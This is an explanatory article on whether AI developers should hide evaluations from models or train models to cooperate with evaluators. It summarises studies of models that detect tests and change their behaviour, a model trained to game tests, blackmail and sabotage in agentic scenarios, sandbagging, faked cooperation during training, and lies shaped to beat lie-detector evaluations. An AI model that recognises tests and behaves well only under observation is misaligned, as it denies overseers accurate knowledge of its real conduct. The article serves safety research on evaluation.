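Critics of concealment argue that controlling a goal-directed model by controlling what it knows is precarious. A highly intelligent model may gather information in ways nobody predicted, and once it learns what its developers were hiding, they no longer control its behaviour. The developers might not notice, because a model that recognises a test behaves well in it, just as a safe model would. The critics also expect beliefs to become harder to control as models get smarter, whereas motives may not become much harder to shape.

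They also argue that evaluators can make only some tests realistic. Evaluators have plenty of real chats and coding sessions to copy, but chief executives don't share records of how they use AI. A misaligned model that knew this could behave well in every coding task, in case it was a test, and misbehave only in work that evaluators can't imitate.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares a model that behaves differently when tested to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The paper argues that ordinary training can lead a model to detect tests and covertly change its behaviour without anyone designing it to. Volkswagen's software came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use. This can work even if models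 recognise every test, but it can only be done after release.

Some gaming of evaluations doesn't depend on what the model knows, so neither hiding the test nor training the model to behave the same when tested would prevent it. Ferrara recounts that in April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick briefly ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but Meta released a different version to the public.

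### Three things a model can believe about a test

A test can predict a model's behaviour in real use, or fail to, whatever the model believes about its situation.

| What the model believes | How the test can work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| This is real use | The test closely imitates the setting where people will use the model | The test imitates the wrong setting |
| It could be either | The model behaves the same despite its uncertainty | Uncertainty makes the model more cautious than it would be in real use |
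| This is a test | The model doesn't act on that belief | The model behaves differently, deliberately or not |

The first row shows that a test can give the wrong result even when the model can't tell it is being tested. For example, a model might do well when it believes it is designing a company's security system alone, but react badly to colleagues when the company then uses it as a member of a team.

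For the second row, evaluators could let a model suspect a test but hide what the test measures. To look harmless, a model might fail a hacking test on purpose but try hard on a helpfulness test, so it would need to know which one it is taking. *HarvestBench* (2026) provides some evidence that this secrecy matters. It is a game that measures whether models will give something up to avoid running over animals, and its usual instructions don't mention that animals count. When the instructions mentioned an evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19% to 10%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's didn't change significantly. When the instructions said that the treatment of animals would affect the score, both models' rates fell below 1%. Part of that second drop is probably ordinary obedience, though, because the new instructions also told the models what the job required.

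Developers could also make real use look more like a test, since the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use shrinks when the model often mistakes real use for a test. This is risky because some models behave worse when they think nothing is real.

In the third row, the model knows it is in a test and the evaluator relies on it not to act on that knowledge. The model might change its behaviour without any plan to deceive, as people often do when they know someone is watching. One proposal is to train models to disregard the consequences of how evaluators will judge them. A reader objected that this restates the goal without explaining how to train such a model.

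### Training models to cooperate with evaluators

In *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and Turner tested a way to make models evaluation-cooperative, which means "helping evaluators arrive at accurate beliefs about their behavior in the deployment distribution". In their experiments, a cooperative model is one that doesn't change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Such a model can still behave badly. If it would blackmail someone in real use, it should do so in the test too.

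They tried to make models cooperate with evaluators through synthetic document finetuning and through a system prompt that told the model to cooperate. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented documents that resemble its original training text. Here, the documents presented cooperation with evaluators as a fact about the model. For comparison, they trained some models on documents about unrelated facts and others on documents describing a wish to sabotage evaluations. They also compared both methods with steering.

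Two of the settings used a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters that Hua, Qin and colleagues had trained to game tests. When it believed it was being evaluated, it added type hints to its Python code, which are notes on what kind of data each variable holds, and it left them out in real use. It also learned to use emoji with real users but not with evaluators. Other settings used ordinary models and Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, fictional situations in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die.

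The gap in these experiments is the difference in behaviour between transcripts where the model remarks on being tested and transcripts where it doesn't. The table gives preliminary results in percentage points.

| Setting | No change | Unrelated documents | Cooperation documents | Cooperation prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, type hints | 51.5 | 40.2 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron, emoji | 47.8 | 60.1 | 5.2 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
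| GPT-4.1-mini, harmful actions | – | 5.0 | 0.3 | – | – |
| GLM-5, harmful actions | 18.9 | – | – | 1.2 | – |
| GLM-5.1, harmful actions | 8.9 | – | – | 0.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4, harmful actions | 47.2 | – | – | 14.9 | – |

Li and Turner report that cooperation documents closed 70–100% of the gap in five of seven settings. In the other two, these documents did about as well as the unrelated documents and the cooperation prompt. Documents about sabotaging evaluations widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap from 5 points to 20, which is good evidence that the content of the documents matters.

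Neither steering nor training on cooperation documents was clearly better. Steering left a larger gap for emoji and a smaller one for type hints, though the margins of error for type hints overlap. It also made the model's written reasoning less faithful to its behaviour. Prompting was less dependable than training, because prompted models sometimes recited the cooperation policy without following it. Models trained on the documents kept cooperating even when told in a prompt that their recent training had been false.

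The documents mostly closed the gap by making models behave worse in transcripts that mentioned a test, so that they behaved more as they did in transcripts that didn't. Cooperation should work this way, since its purpose is to reveal bad behaviour. A developer who adopts the method should therefore expect some safety scores to fall, and might be tempted to abandon the method because of this.

Something other than the cooperation message must explain most of the drop in GLM-5.1's gap, because a prompt against cooperation cut the gap from 8.9 points to 0.5, almost as much as the cooperation prompt did. In Claude Opus 4, the prompt against cooperation reduced the gap only to 37.4 points, so the message clearly made a difference in that model.

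A larger weakness is how the experiments measure the gap. If a model recognises every test, remarks on half of them and behaves well in all of them, its measured gap is zero, however badly it behaves in real use. In *HarvestBench*, models' remarks that the task was a game or a simulation didn't predict whether they spared animals, yet telling Sonnet 5 about the evaluation nearly halved its kill rate. The paper on the cooperation experiments acknowledges that models can game tests without saying so, and suggests that future work use probes to look for unspoken awareness.

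The Nemotron model also had no reason to hide its habits. It wrote type hints in tests because it had been trained to. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a model had goals of its own that an accurate test would endanger.

### Does the training carry over?

A developer could train a model directly on test scenarios until it behaved the same with and without signs of a test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that a similar shortcut can improve a test score without fixing the underlying problem. They wanted to reduce misbehaviour in the agentic misalignment scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar temptations, collected responses in which the model resisted, and trained on those.

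| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training models on temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test, but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such temptations and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

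The advice data worked better, although it looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model helped them think it through without taking any action itself. The advice data matched the result of the largest set of temptations with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on it did best of the experimental models in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. The result depended on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

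Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitutional documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for cooperation training, which uses the same kind of documents. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in an environment that encourages this. Models can learn to please graders in the same way.

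They also found that models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. A model might likewise learn that the character Claude cooperates with evaluators without fully cooperating itself. The constitution already asks for something close to cooperation with evaluations, and Claude Opus 4.7 describes itself as cooperative, but evaluation awareness remains a concern. Supporters of cooperation training reply that emphasizing cooperation more would probably reduce gaming somewhat.

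### Could a model fake cooperation?

A misaligned model has a reason to appear cooperative while its developers train and test it. *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) warns that models might comply selectively during training to protect their early preferences from change. The developer would then see the gap between tested and untested behavior close in every experiment, because the model had learned which experiments measure it.

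A lie detector may not help researchers check whether a model behaves differently when tested. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes how a capable model might recognise that researchers were evaluating a lie detector, tell easily detected lies during the evaluation and save subtler ones for real use. Nobody appears to have studied this directly. It may be easier to handle than other kinds of gaming, since researchers can verify whether a lie got past the detector and can train a model to try as hard as possible to fool it. It is unclear whether such training would prevent a model from adapting to the evaluation.

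Supporters of cooperation training think it can work even on a misaligned model. They compare it to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it normally refuses. A jailbreak can get a model to help hack a bank without giving it a general goal of robbing banks. Similarly, a strong habit of cooperating with evaluators might override a model's other goals during a test. Whether it would is an empirical question, and supporters concede that the habit would have more difficulty overriding goals that a model pursued more intensely.

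Critics doubt that the habit of cooperation would survive training. Developers can describe cooperation in documents, but they can't directly reward it, because they don't know what the model would have done if it weren't being tested. Heavy reinforcement learning could then erode the habit if cooperating conflicted with earning reward. The critics also point out that anyone convinced by the jailbreak comparison should be equally willing to let an untrusted model monitor other models, since that too would require only a strong enough habit of honest monitoring.

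### Why cooperation still needs hidden tests

The best argument for hiding tests is that it doesn't require trusting the model. Developers run many safety tests because the model might be working against them, and a test that is accurate only when the model cooperates can't detect such a model. A hidden test works on hostile and cooperative models alike, as long as the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

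Evaluators also need disguised tests to find out whether cooperation training worked, but the better a model is at spotting tests, the more runs it takes to show that it isn't cooperating. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it detects a test. Evaluators would never catch it with openly announced tests. If it recognises 70% of disguised tests, it misbehaves in 3% of them, and about 100 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it recognises 99%, the rate falls to 0.1% and evaluators need about 3,000 runs for the same chance.

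Using both methods reduces the gap further than using either one alone. Suppose *q* − *r* is 10 percentage points and *h* − *f* is 0.8, which gives a gap of 8 points. A better disguise that halves *h* − *f* would alone cut the gap to 4 points. Cooperation training that removes 80% of *q* − *r* would alone cut it to 1.6 points. Together they would cut it to 0.8 points, if neither interferes with the other.

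The two approaches might interfere with each other. Documents used in cooperation training discuss evaluators and could teach a model more about tests, while a developer relying on concealment would filter such documents out. Supporters of cooperation training accept some filtering, such as removing stories about malevolent AIs from early training data, because this shapes a model's values while they are forming. They object to hiding facts from a model that already has goals.

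### What concealment costs in trust

Evaluators who invent situations also give models a reason to doubt what people tell them. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers this a real drawback, though one usually worth accepting. It matters most if developers ever want to make a deal with a model. They might offer it resources in exchange for evidence that its goals differ from theirs, or pay it to show its full abilities instead of sandbagging. A model that has learned how often people test AIs with made-up scenarios could reasonably suspect that the offer was also made up.

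Finnveden doesn't ask evaluators to stop using honeypots. Developers could keep most of the benefit by telling models that some of what they see about opportunities to misbehave is false, without revealing which parts. This would leave models uncertain, but developers would not strictly be deceiving them. Experiments that study models' psychology by putting them in all kinds of strange situations are harder to reconcile with trust, because they could make models doubt any offer. Redwood Research proposes three partial solutions: never faking the kinds of deals that developers may one day want to offer sincerely, reserving a special string of text for honest statements, and compensating models that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if those people deceived them.

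Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to deceive a model in any text between two secret or public tags. It would block outsiders from using the tags, log every authorised use and publish quarterly compliance reports. False statements could still appear between the tags in early training data, and in attacks on models that had learned to expect them. Outside the tags, the company could still run disguised tests, but it could not make a fake offer of cooperation to a model that didn't know about the policy. Forethought acknowledges that limiting such experiments would also limit what developers can learn about a model's behaviour and intentions.
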